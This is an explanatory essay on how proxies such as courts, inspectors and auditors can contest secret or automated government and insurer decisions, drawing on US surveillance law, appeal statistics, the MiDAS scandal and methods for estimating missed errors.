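# Who can contest an AI system's decision when no affected party can sue

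## Why affected people may be unable to challenge a decision

Governments use software, and increasingly artificial intelligence (AI), to help decide whom to watch, whom to stop at a border, whom to keep off an aeroplane and, in war, what to strike. Someone who loses a welfare benefit can usually ask why, appeal and eventually sue, but someone on a secret watchlist often cannot, and may never learn that an official or software has assessed them. For such cases, governments and courts have set up proxies, which are people, bodies or procedures that contest a decision in place of those it affects. Examples include a security-cleared lawyer in a closed hearing, an inspector who audits a watchlist, and software that generates test cases to expose a model's mistakes. How well a proxy can contest a decision depends on what has kept the affected people from doing so. Most of the court cases on this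 subject concern human decisions or very simple software, so applying them to AI requires some inference.

A civil engineer in Nairobi applies for a visa to attend a conference in Chicago. A vetting system searches government databases for her name, email address and phone number, finds messages between her number and a man whom an intelligence agency is watching, and gives her application a high risk score. An official reads the score and refuses the visa. But her phone company reissued the number to her last spring, and the messages belong to its previous owner. She could prove this with a phone bill. The engineer and her score are hypothetical, but Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a major American surveillance law, allowed agencies to search the communications they had collected in order to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, according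 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

### Notice

Notice means telling a person that someone has made a decision about them, and on what basis. The engineer knows that she has no visa, but she may learn nothing more. US immigration law normally requires the consular officer to name the legal provision behind a refusal, but it exempts refusals on criminal and security grounds. She has no way to guess that she should send a phone bill. The man at the other end of the messages gets no notice, because surveillance is of little use once its target knows about it.

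Section 702 lets intelligence agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, without a court order for each target. American communications companies must help. Once a year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit the categories of intelligence they want, with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the package or demands changes, and agency staff then choose the individual phone numbers and email addresses. The court's orders are generally secret when it issues them. Congress let the provision lapse on 12 June 2026, but transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026)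 noted that nobody had yet tested this arrangement in court, although the surveillance court accepted a similar reading of a predecessor law in 2008. The law was still lapsed and collection was still running in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives an estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. In 2025 the government also gave notice in 6 criminal proceedings that it meant to use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance or searches. None of the notices in 2023, 2024 or 2025 involved information from Section 702. The government has a duty to notify only when it wants to use the material against someone in a proceeding, and most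 foreigners abroad will never face an American court. The two figures cannot be used to calculate a notification rate because they count different things. The first figure counts targets, which can be groups as well as individuals, and treats two email addresses as two targets until an agency links them to the same person. The second counts court proceedings and covers other powers besides Section 702, such as physical searches.

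### Standing

If the engineer suspects what has happened and sues, a US federal court will first ask whether she has standing, which requires her to show a harm of her own.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 itself. Their work involved calls and emails with people abroad who were likely targets, and some of them had started flying out to meet contacts rather than phone them. The Supreme Court turned them away by five votes to four. They could not show that the government had intercepted their communications, or that interception was "certainly impending". The air fares did not help, because the plaintiffs had chosen to spend the money on a fear that might be groundless. The majority listed what they would have to guess: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use Section 702 rather than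 some other power, that the surveillance court would approve, that the interception would succeed, and that their own words would be in the haul. The defendant held the answer to every one of these questions and was not obliged to give it. (European courts have let some people challenge secret surveillance without such proof.)

The plaintiffs objected that on this reasoning nobody could ever challenge the law. The majority replied that the surveillance court reviews the programme, that communications companies can contest the orders they receive, and that criminal defendants will get notice if prosecutors use the material. The first two replies rely on a proxy to act for the people affected. The third seems weak because prosecutors gave no Section 702 notices for three years, though we cannot tell from the figures whether they avoided such evidence or used it without saying so.

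*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) involved a crude automated score. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a product that compared people's first and last names, but not their birth dates, with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. Sergio Ramirez learned that he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same sort of misleading alert. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages for the alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because TransUnion had not passed on their alerts during the period in question. It added that they could not claim distress at the risk of disclosure either, because nothing showed they had known about the alerts.

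On this reasoning, a wrong secret score does not entitle anyone to damages while it merely sits in a database, and by the time an official acts on it, the person may have no way of finding out. The engineer is better placed than most of the people in these two cases because she at least knows that her visa was refused, but she has no way to connect the refusal to the phone number.

### Evidence the court will not hear

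A plaintiff with standing still has to prove the case, and the US government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. Elizabeth Goitein's *The State Secrets Sidestep* traces this state secrets privilege to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit brought by three widows whose husbands died in a military plane crash. The Supreme Court did not read the accident report before upholding the government's refusal to hand it over. The case continued without the report, and the widows settled.

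Since 2001 governments of both parties have gone much further and asked judges to dismiss the whole suit at the start. Goitein finds courts willing to do so when the plaintiff cannot make a case without the secret material, when the defendant cannot mount a defence without it, or when the secret and public facts are so entangled that a trial would risk a leak. She objects partly because nobody has identified the evidence at that stage, so the judge is accepting the government's prediction of what it will contain. She also calls the approach a "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose" rule, because the plaintiff always bears the loss when evidence is excluded, even when the government is the defendant and chose to withhold it.

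The Supreme Court ruled on the state secrets privilege twice in 2022 and strengthened it both times. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner whom the CIA had waterboarded more than eighty times wanted two CIA contractors to testify for a Polish investigation into a secret prison in Poland. A former Polish president had publicly acknowledged Poland's cooperation with the CIA, and in 2014 the European Court of Human Rights had found beyond reasonable doubt that the CIA had held him there. The Supreme Court still treated the prison's existence as a state secret, reasoning that confirmation by insiders would damage the trust of foreign intelligence services. Goitein thinks the dismissal should set little precedent, because the suit used an unusual statute for gathering evidence for foreign proceedings. Even so, a leak or a newspaper story may not be enough to get a fact into court.

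*FBI v. Fazaga* began with an informant who posed as a convert to Islam in southern California and secretly recorded hundreds of hours of conversation. He later swore that FBI officials had told him to watch Muslims in the area generally. Members of the community sued. Under a procedure in FISA, a judge can privately review surveillance files that the plaintiffs cannot see and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. The Supreme Court held that this procedure does not displace the state secrets privilege, and sent the case back to the lower courts. Shirin Sinnar, in *A Label Covering a "Multitude of Sins"*, argues that the ruling most harms people who have no independent evidence that they were watched. The *Fazaga* plaintiffs had some evidence because the informant spoke about what he had done.

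Neither case involved an AI model, but the rulings don't depend on who or what made the decision. The government could therefore try making the same claim about a vetting model's inputs, its test results or the data a contractor used to train it.

### People abroad, the dead, and crowds

The engineer also faces an obstacle because she is in Nairobi. American courts have long refused, with narrow exceptions, to review a consular officer's visa decision, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024). Section 702 targets are in a similar position because they are, almost by definition, foreigners outside the country.

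People killed in a military strike cannot object, and their relatives may not know whom to blame. In *Losing public law values*, a book extract published by the Miller Center, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks points out that classification can hide even whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a drone strike. Judges rarely hear such cases, so they seldom rule on who was responsible.

An error that affects many people can also go unchallenged. If the vetting system assumes that every reissued phone number has always had the same owner, it will repeat the engineer's mistake many times. Each applicant sees only one refusal and has little reason to spend years on a lawsuit. No applicant can examine all the refusals together, which is the only way to see the fault clearly.

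### When the officials cannot explain the decision either

So far the obstacle has been that the government will not say why it acted, but with AI it may also be unable to. Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and in a 2025 book of the same name. Secrecy stops outsiders from seeing what an agency has done, and the model's opacity stops the agency's own staff from seeing why the system made its recommendation. In her view, each problem makes the other harder to deal with. An overseer with access to the classified material may find that an official cannot explain the recommendation, and neither can the colleagues who might have caught the problem informally.

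Deeks's most concrete example is the agency lawyer, who can ask a human analyst for reasons but will find it much harder to learn which factors an algorithm weighs, or what data a contractor trained it on, and so whether the government collected that data lawfully. She recalls that even without AI, ODNI once misdescribed National Security Agency surveillance tools to the surveillance court because it had misunderstood them. She also expects a "double unaccountability", because it is already hard to learn which office made an error, and with AI the blame may lie with a developer, a trainer or a user.

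Deeks supports this with reasoning and examples from real programmes, not measurements. The argument applies better to some mistakes than to others. The engineer's phone number causes an error however the model works, and she could correct it without understanding machine learning if someone told her which number the system had looked up. In her case, secrecy causes nearly all the harm. Opacity causes harm when the official would like to tell her what counted against her but does not know.

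Deeks calls those who act for the public "secrecy surrogates". The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she added technology companies, states and localities, and foreign allies, which have some leverage over the government because it needs them for its operations. "None of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight," she said at a talk described by Handrinos (2026) in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, is more doubtful. She argues that AI companies are unlikely to restrain agencies because they are pressing agencies to adopt their products and warning against regulation. The reports that Congress receives on covert action and the use of force are built around separate,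 identifiable events, but an AI system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock. The privacy and civil liberties offices inside agencies have historically lacked the access and resources for the work.

Most of these surrogates look after the public's interest in lawful and competent government. That overlaps with the engineer's interest but is not the same. A senator could force an agency to disclose its model's error rate and never come across her phone number. For the narrower job of contesting decisions as she would have contested hers, somebody has to have four things:

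1. Knowledge of the decision. This includes some idea of what it rested on. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not get it, and most of the people in the *TransUnion* class seem to have had no idea there was anything to ask about.
2. Contrary information. The engineer has the phone bill. Agencies do sometimes find such things on their own, and ODNI gives the example of a search which shows an analyst that a traveller with a terrorist's name and similar travel patterns is somebody else. But this happens only if the correcting fact is already in the government's hands and someone looks for it.
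3. A motive to object. The engineer wants to go to Chicago. An official who reviews several hundred files a month has a weaker reason to press on any one of them, and perhaps a career reason not to.
4. Power to force an answer. The *Fazaga* plaintiffs knew about the informant and had every reason to object, and they were still arguing about whether a court could look at the evidence.

The engineer in Nairobi has a reason to contest the decision and a phone bill that could serve as evidence, but doesn't know about the decision and has no power to challenge it. Official reviewers tend to have that knowledge and power but lack the engineer's evidence and motive. According to ODNI, Justice Department staff review every targeting decision that the National Security Agency makes under Section 702, and the agency must write down the facts behind each one. These reviewers can report a breach to the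 surveillance court, but they read the agency's own account of the facts and don't see the engineer's phone bill.

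## What affected people find when they can object, and how to compare a proxy with them

The engineer in Nairobi could correct her file with a phone bill, but we can't tell from one invented case how often people have evidence like that, or how often an official reviewer would catch the error without it. American health insurance and unemployment benefits provide better evidence. People in both systems get letters about decisions that software helps make, they can appeal, and the outcomes are counted. The figures give some idea of what people know about their own cases, and of how many never object even when they have the right to. They don't show how often a watchlist or a vetting model goes wrong, because none of these insurance and benefits decisions is secret and humans made many of them.

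### Four kinds of error

A record error is a decision based on the wrong identity or on a false or outdated fact, like the reissued phone number. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of private health insurers by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, describes a similar case. An insurer had approved radiation therapy for a 74-year-old with prostate cancer, but then refused to pay because its computer had not recognised the approved dates. The insurer reversed its decision after the clinic sent a screenshot of the approval. Affected people are usually well placed to catch record errors, because they know the facts about themselves and often have a document to prove them.

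A context error occurs when the facts are true but the decider doesn't know the innocent explanation for them. Suppose the engineer really had exchanged those messages, because the man under surveillance was her landlord and her roof was leaking. Every entry in the database would be accurate, so a reviewer who checked the file against its sources would find nothing to correct. The engineer could explain the messages in a sentence. The affected person's advantage over a proxy is probably greatest with this kind of error.

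A rule error occurs when the decider applies an unlawful rule or misapplies a lawful one. The same audit describes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who needed a walker. The insurer refused because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's coverage rule for walkers had no such limit. The patient could tell that a cane was not enough but had little reason to know the coverage rule. Someone who reads such rules for a living is better placed to object, if they can find out which rule the insurer applied.

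Errors that form a pattern, such as bias against a group, are visible only across many decisions. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of requests from everyone else, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The inspector general asked for an explanation but did not call the gap a fault, since it may have a medical reason. An auditor with all the refusal letters is best placed to see the gap.

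These types overlap, especially when software repeats a mistake. One insurer's system chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which looks like a record error in a single file. The insurer noticed the mistake only when the inspector general asked for that file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

### Appeals against health insurers

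Medicare Advantage is the version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, that private insurers run. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per patient, so they can profit by refusing care. They require doctors to get approval in advance for some treatments, a process called prior authorisation.

In 2024, the latest year with full counts, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers changed their decision at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals. That is about 380,000 successful appeals, while about 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed.

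Newer figures are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a 2025 reversal rate of 67% for non-urgent requests at six of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, but insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals behind that percentage.

The totals do not separate denials that involved AI from the rest. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal documents from UnitedHealthcare. The company's denial rate for nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review. Early tests of one tool had produced faster reviews and more denials. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Its contractor naviHealth also used an algorithm,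 nH Predict, to forecast how much care a patient would need, though UnitedHealthcare says the algorithm did not determine who was admitted to a nursing facility.

In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing admission at the 19 insurers that the inspector general examined. When patients appealed its denials, the insurers reversed 97% of them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed skilled nursing denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These rates are alarming, but they reflect a process that involves people as well as the algorithm, so they don't show how much the algorithm contributed.

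### Michigan's fraud software

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. MiDAS was conventional software, not a trained AI model. It decided many cases alone and passed others to an investigator. FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

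After Congressman Sander Levin asked for an inquiry, Michigan re-examined 22,427 automated cases and found an error rate of 93%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) describes a later, fuller review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Staff reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The second rate may be lower partly because investigators were involved, or because the computer sent them a different kind of case.

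Another 4,955 fraud cases from the period had gone through appeals, which suggests that people appealed only about 7% of the findings. But the state auditor found that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists similar obstacles elsewhere: lack of notice, poor explanations, no instructions for appealing, cost, time and not knowing one's rights.

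The reversals involved at least three of the four error types. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing data. Because of it, the system often accused people without all the necessary information, which led to record errors. There were also context errors. In most reversals during the last review, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The overpayment was real, but the state was wrong about the reason for it. A reversal therefore cleared the claimant of fraud but did not always show that the payment had been correct.

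The rule error came from averaging wages. Employers report wages by the quarter, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks. Suppose a welder earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as though the welder earned $500 every week, even during the claim. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one batch to averaged wages. The state's final account emphasizes overpayments without intent more, perhaps because many cases had both problems.

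The agency's own staff identified tens of thousands of bad findings by reviewing cases, without needing new evidence from claimants. A proxy with access to the files could presumably have found many of them too, and much earlier. Staff may still have missed errors that only the claimant could explain, since hearings, as the state acknowledged, often bring out facts the agency never had.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

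Appeal results vary widely between systems, and even between treatments within Medicare Advantage. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals. Henry reports in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that the figure for inpatient rehabilitation was 43%, and that only about a third of patients appealed these two kinds of denial.

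| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | about a third | 43% | Henry |
| Government-run Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | KFF |
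| MiDAS fraud findings, 2013–15 | about 7% | 92% | Michigan Talent Investment Agency; Open Minds |

The four-in-five overturn rate in the first row covers only denials that people chose to appeal, so it does not show that four in five of all denials are wrong. Someone with a determined doctor and a clear medical record is more likely to appeal than someone with a weak case, which pushes the overturn rate above the true error rate. Someone who is very ill, or who cannot understand the letter, may give up on a strong case, which has the opposite effect.

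The 2024 appeal figures are consistent with a wide range of error rates. Of all denials, 11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of those were reversed. If every reversal corrected a real error, about 9.3% of all denials were wrong and successfully appealed. If all the other appealed denials were right, the total error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if the 88.5% that nobody appealed were all correct, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

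A reversal on appeal does not always correct an error. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later sent. A Medicare Advantage insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid outside scrutiny, because any denial it upholds on the first appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Appeals also don't reveal mistaken approvals, because patients have no reason to challenge them.

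Finding an error rate requires checking a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appealed them. The inspector general's 2022 audit checked such a sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, though three of the denials turned out to be ineligible. Coding experts compared each file with the coverage rules. Where medical judgement was needed, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the audit counted a treatment as medically necessary. The audit found that 13.3% of the denials should have been approvals, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%.

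Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials that year, about six times the error rate the auditors found. In Michigan the two figures were much closer. There, 92% of appealed fraud findings were overturned, and staff who reviewed the unappealed cases reversed about 70%. A very high overturn rate is therefore a good reason to check the decisions nobody appealed, but we cannot use it to predict how many of them are wrong.

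From the random sample, the auditors also estimated that the insurers had wrongly denied 1,631 requests in that week and had reversed 343 of them, about a fifth, within three months, mostly after appeals. Every wrongly denied request in the sample that went to appeal succeeded, so the main problem was that people did not appeal.

### Faults that ordinary users noticed

Appeals deal with one person's case at a time, but users of a public system can compare results and find patterns of error that none of them could see alone. In September 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic cropping tool, which chose the part of a photo to show in a preview, was more likely to show white faces than Black ones. They tested it by posting tall images with a face at each end. Twitter had tested the tool for racial and gender bias before launch and said it had found no evidence of either. Its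 researchers looked again and in May 2021 reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% departure in favour of women. The users were right that the tool was biased, but the most striking pictures they shared were a poor guide to the size of the bias.

Hotel guests did something similar. In *"Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear"*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three websites and found that one site inflated the scores of poor and middling hotels by up to 37%. The researchers also found 162 reviewers who had discovered the bias themselves. Some had given a hotel the lowest possible marks and then noticed that the site displayed a higher score than they intended.

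In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining a model that detects toxic comments. The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, as well as some that had received less attention, including veiled hate speech that the model let through and reclaimed slurs that it wrongly flagged. The study was small, and an "error" partly meant that a participant disagreed with the model, which is a looser test than whether a phone number belongs to the right person. But the participants knew things about how people use such language that an expert auditor might not think to test.

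All these users could see the system's outputs and try again with new inputs, which people on a secret watchlist cannot do. An agency could still use some of their knowledge. It could let Kenyans who know how local phone companies reissue numbers test a copy of its vetting system on invented applicants, without revealing anything about real ones.

### Estimating what a proxy misses

A proxy's catch rate is the share it finds of the errors that affected people raise or would have raised. This is more useful than the number of errors the proxy finds. If an inspector acting as a proxy finds 40 errors in a vetting system, we can't tell from the count whether the inspector is thorough or the system is terrible.

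The health insurance figures give a crude example. In 2018, insurers reversed about 86,000 of 1.5 million denials after appeals, or nearly 6%. In the inspector general's 2019 sample, 2.8% of denials both failed the auditors' check and were reversed within three months. If we treat the auditors as a proxy and the reversals as the errors that patients raised, the catch rate is about half. In the other half, patients may have brought new evidence, or insurers may have given way without having been wrong. This estimate is very rough, because the two figures cover different years and insurers, and sampling error alone could put the 2.8% anywhere from 1.4% to 5.7%.

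Secret decisions usually have no list of appeals, so an evaluator needs another way to estimate how many errors a proxy misses, such as planting errors in advance. Suppose the evaluator puts 50 false entries into copies of real files, without telling the proxy which ones, and the proxy finds 30. It detected 60% of them, although with only 50 planted errors the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 72%. If the proxy also finds 24 real errors in the same files, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the files contain about 24 / 0.6 = 40 real errors, and the proxy has missed about 16.

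Researchers have also used planted errors to test AI auditors, but somebody has to think of the errors first. A wrong phone number is easy to plant. It is harder to plant an innocent explanation like the engineer's leaking roof, because the file looks the same whether or not the person has one. These tests are therefore likely to overrate a proxy that is good with records and poor with context.

An evaluator can also wait until a government opens its files, loses a lawsuit or holds an inquiry, then compare what the proxy reported at the time with what affected people say once they know what happened. This is possible with Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The comparison uses affected people's own explanations, but it may take years, and the cases that come to light are often the ones somebody fought over. An agency could reduce that bias by choosing old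 cases at random once secrecy no longer matters and asking the people in them what they would have said.

The third option compares two searches of the same decisions. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching and marking some, returning them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Let n1 be the number of errors the proxy finds, n2 the number affected people find, m the number that both find, and N the unknown total. If the searches are independent, the proxy should find the same share of the affected people's errors as it finds of all errors, so m / n2 = n1 / N. Rearranging gives:

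N = (n1 × n2) / m

Suppose the proxy finds 40 errors, affected people find 60, and 12 errors are in both sets. The estimated total is (40 × 60) / 12 = 200. The proxy's catch rate is 12 / 60, or 20%. Together they found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different errors, which leaves an estimated 112 that neither found. The catch rate excludes the 28 errors that only the proxy found, but those should also count in the proxy's favor.

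The estimated total depends heavily on how many errors both searches find. With 9 shared errors instead of 12, it would be 267, and with 15 it would be 160. With no shared errors, the formula gives no estimate. Both searches must also cover the same decisions, and someone has to check that the errors are real and decide which ones match.

Independence is harder to secure because some errors are conspicuous, such as a birth date that makes a traveller 140 years old, and both searches will tend to find those. The table shows a system with 40 conspicuous errors and 400 hidden ones. The proxy and affected people each find half of the conspicuous errors, but the proxy finds 5% of the hidden ones and affected people find 10%.

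| | Errors that exist | Proxy finds | Affected people find | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Hidden | 400 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 440 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 60 and 12 as before, so the formula again gives 200, but the true total is 440. The two searches together missed 352 errors, compared with 112 if the total were 200. The proxy still caught 20% of the errors on the affected people's list, but it found only 9% of all errors. Both searches tend to find conspicuous errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

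If an evaluator can sort the errors into the two groups, applying the formula to each gives the correct totals of 40 and 400. In practice, the groups will rarely be so clear, and an estimate based on two shared errors is unreliable. Sorting by error type should still help, because the formula can also overestimate the total when affected people mostly find context errors and the proxy mostly finds pattern errors, so that their lists hardly overlap.

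When affected people cannot search at all, an evaluator could compare two proxies instead. But two inspectors who read the agency's file on the engineer will both miss her phone bill. Their lists may agree closely, and the formula will then give a low estimate of the errors left to find.

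## What a proxy must be able to see in an AI system

The engineer's file may contain only a score and a refusal, and the official who signed it may be unable to explain either. To contest the score, a proxy needs much more than the file contains, and somebody has to decide to keep those additional records before anyone suspects a mistake.

### Five kinds of record

An audit log stores the inputs, model version, output and human action behind a decision. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) adds that it should capture the "state of the world" when the system decided. For the engineer, that includes what the phone database showed on the day the system scored her. Without a log, if the phone company corrects the database a month later, a proxy who looks up her number will find the right owner and no trace of the mistake. The log also has to cover every route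 into the data. The FBI, for example, had a search filter that left no record.

Developers update models, and some models keep learning from new data, so a proxy needs a saved copy of the version that produced the contested score. Suppose the version in use in March counted an applicant's religion against her, which the agency's rules forbid, and the developer removed that factor in June. Tests of the current version in July would miss the error, although the March refusals would still stand. The saved copy must include the cut-off for refusal and, for a language model, the written instructions it received.

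Rerun access means that a proxy can run the case again with one input changed. It matters most for context errors. If the watched man was the engineer's landlord, the proxy cannot tell which of a hundred true facts needs an explanation. If the score drops when the proxy takes out the messages, the proxy knows to find out who the man was to her. (Software can run such tests by the thousand.)

Pattern errors are hard to see without error rates for comparable cases, because an average can hide them. Suppose an agency tests its system on 10,000 harmless applicants and the system wrongly flags 200 of them, or 2%. If 200 of the applicants had reissued phone numbers and the system flagged 60 of those, the error rate is 30% for people like the engineer and about 1.4% for everyone else. Calculating these rates requires knowing which applicants were harmless, which is difficult with real refusals because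 an applicant who has to stay in Nairobi never gets the chance to attend the conference and return home without doing harm.

The last record shows what was on the reviewing official's screen, which documents the official opened, how long the decision took and whether it followed the recommendation. Some rules require a human to decide. An official who spends four seconds on each file and never departs from the score is arguably breaking such a rule, but a proxy who saw only the signed refusal would miss this rule error. The proxy would also miss some context errors, such as when the official never opened a letter of explanation.

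### One wrong score, three levels of access

Suppose the vetting system gives scores from 0 to 100 and recommends refusal at 70 or above, and the engineer scored 83. A proxy who has only the score can confirm that 83 is above 70 and that the official followed the recommendation, so the decision looks sound.

A proxy who has the inputs can see the messages between her number and the watched man, a match between her number and his contact list, and two trips to a neighbouring country. If the log gives dates, the proxy may notice that the messages stopped last spring and ask the phone company when it assigned her the number. That could be enough to find the error. But a real file might contain hundreds of inputs, any of which could be out of date, and the proxy has no particular reason to start with this one.

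Rerun access helps the proxy choose, though changing one input at a time can mislead:

| Version of the case | Score |
|---|---|
| As decided | 83 |
| Without the messages | 79 |
| Without the contact-list match | 80 |
| Without the trips | 78 |
| Without the messages or the contact-list match | 31 |

When the proxy changes one input at a time, the trips seem to matter most and no change brings the score below 70. This is because either sign of contact with the man is enough to keep the score high. Both signs came from the same phone number, and when the proxy removes them together, the score falls to 31. The log therefore has to record where each input came from, and the proxy needs permission to change several inputs at once.

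The rerun shows that the refusal depended on the phone number, but not that the number had changed hands. The evidence for that is still in a phone bill in Nairobi, though the proxy now has a good reason to contact the phone company. If the model's output varies between runs, the proxy will also have to run each version several times before treating a difference of a few points as meaningful.

### What public defenders could not get

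US public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, have more sources of information than most proxies in secret cases. They can talk to their client, and a court can order the prosecution to hand over material. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defence about software that police and forensic laboratories use. The interviews took place between December 2022 and August 2023 and covered tools including facial recognition, gunshot detectors and programs that interpret mixtures of several people's DNA.

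Some defenders did not know that software had been used. Several believed that police were hiding their use of facial recognition and disclosing only that an eyewitness had identified the suspect. DNA reports sometimes gave a statistic that only the new software produces but did not name the software, and lawyers who had not learned to recognise the wording did not realise it had been used.

The records were often incomplete or missing. One defender described a facial recognition system that returned around 200 possible matches, but police had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight. Another participant asked a software company for its bug reports and learned it had none. Defenders also wanted error rates from conditions like those in their own cases. One had seen no study of how a widely used gunshot detector performs in big cities, where tall buildings and traffic might cause errors.

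The DNA software raised the issue of rerun access. An analyst enters an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, along with two competing accounts of who they were, and the program calculates how much better one account explains the evidence than the other. Laboratories typically ran only the prosecution's version. Defenders usually lacked the software and training to run another, and the laboratory might be unable or unwilling to run it for them.

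Companies also refused access by claiming trade secrets. One participant described a confidentiality agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent. When a judge allowed close scrutiny, prosecutors and companies sometimes withdrew the evidence. That may help the client, but it leaves the tool unexamined for the next defendant. An agency could similarly avoid scrutiny of a secret score by quietly reversing the one decision a proxy has asked about.

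The interviews show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are. Jin and Salehi recruited partly through a defence lawyers' mailing list and did not interview prosecutors, laboratories or developers. But if lawyers with clients and court orders struggled to get a log or a rerun, an official with only a right to read files is unlikely to do better.

### Outputs, internals and documents

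A proxy who can submit invented cases and read the scores has access only to outputs. This can be enough to find a pattern error. For example, the proxy could submit a thousand pairs of applicants who differ only in whether their phone number has had a previous owner, and compare the scores. But the proxy will miss faults that depend on an input nobody thinks to try, and will not learn why the scores differ. If the agency provides a separate copy of the system for testing, that copy may use cleaner data than the live system.

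Access to internals means access to the source code or, for a trained model, the numbers set by training. In ordinary software like Michigan's MiDAS, a programmer reading the code could find the instruction to average wages. A large neural network contains no such instruction, only a vast set of numbers that researchers can partly interpret. A proxy with a few days to examine one person's case would probably learn more from seeing the inputs and rerunning the system than from those numbers. Internals are more useful to an expert team looking for behaviour that no test case has triggered.

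Documents can be the easiest form of access. A sentence in a manual stating that the system refreshes its phone records once a year would point directly to the engineer's problem. Training and test records can also reveal that nobody checked the system on Kenyan phone numbers, which neither the outputs nor the code would show.

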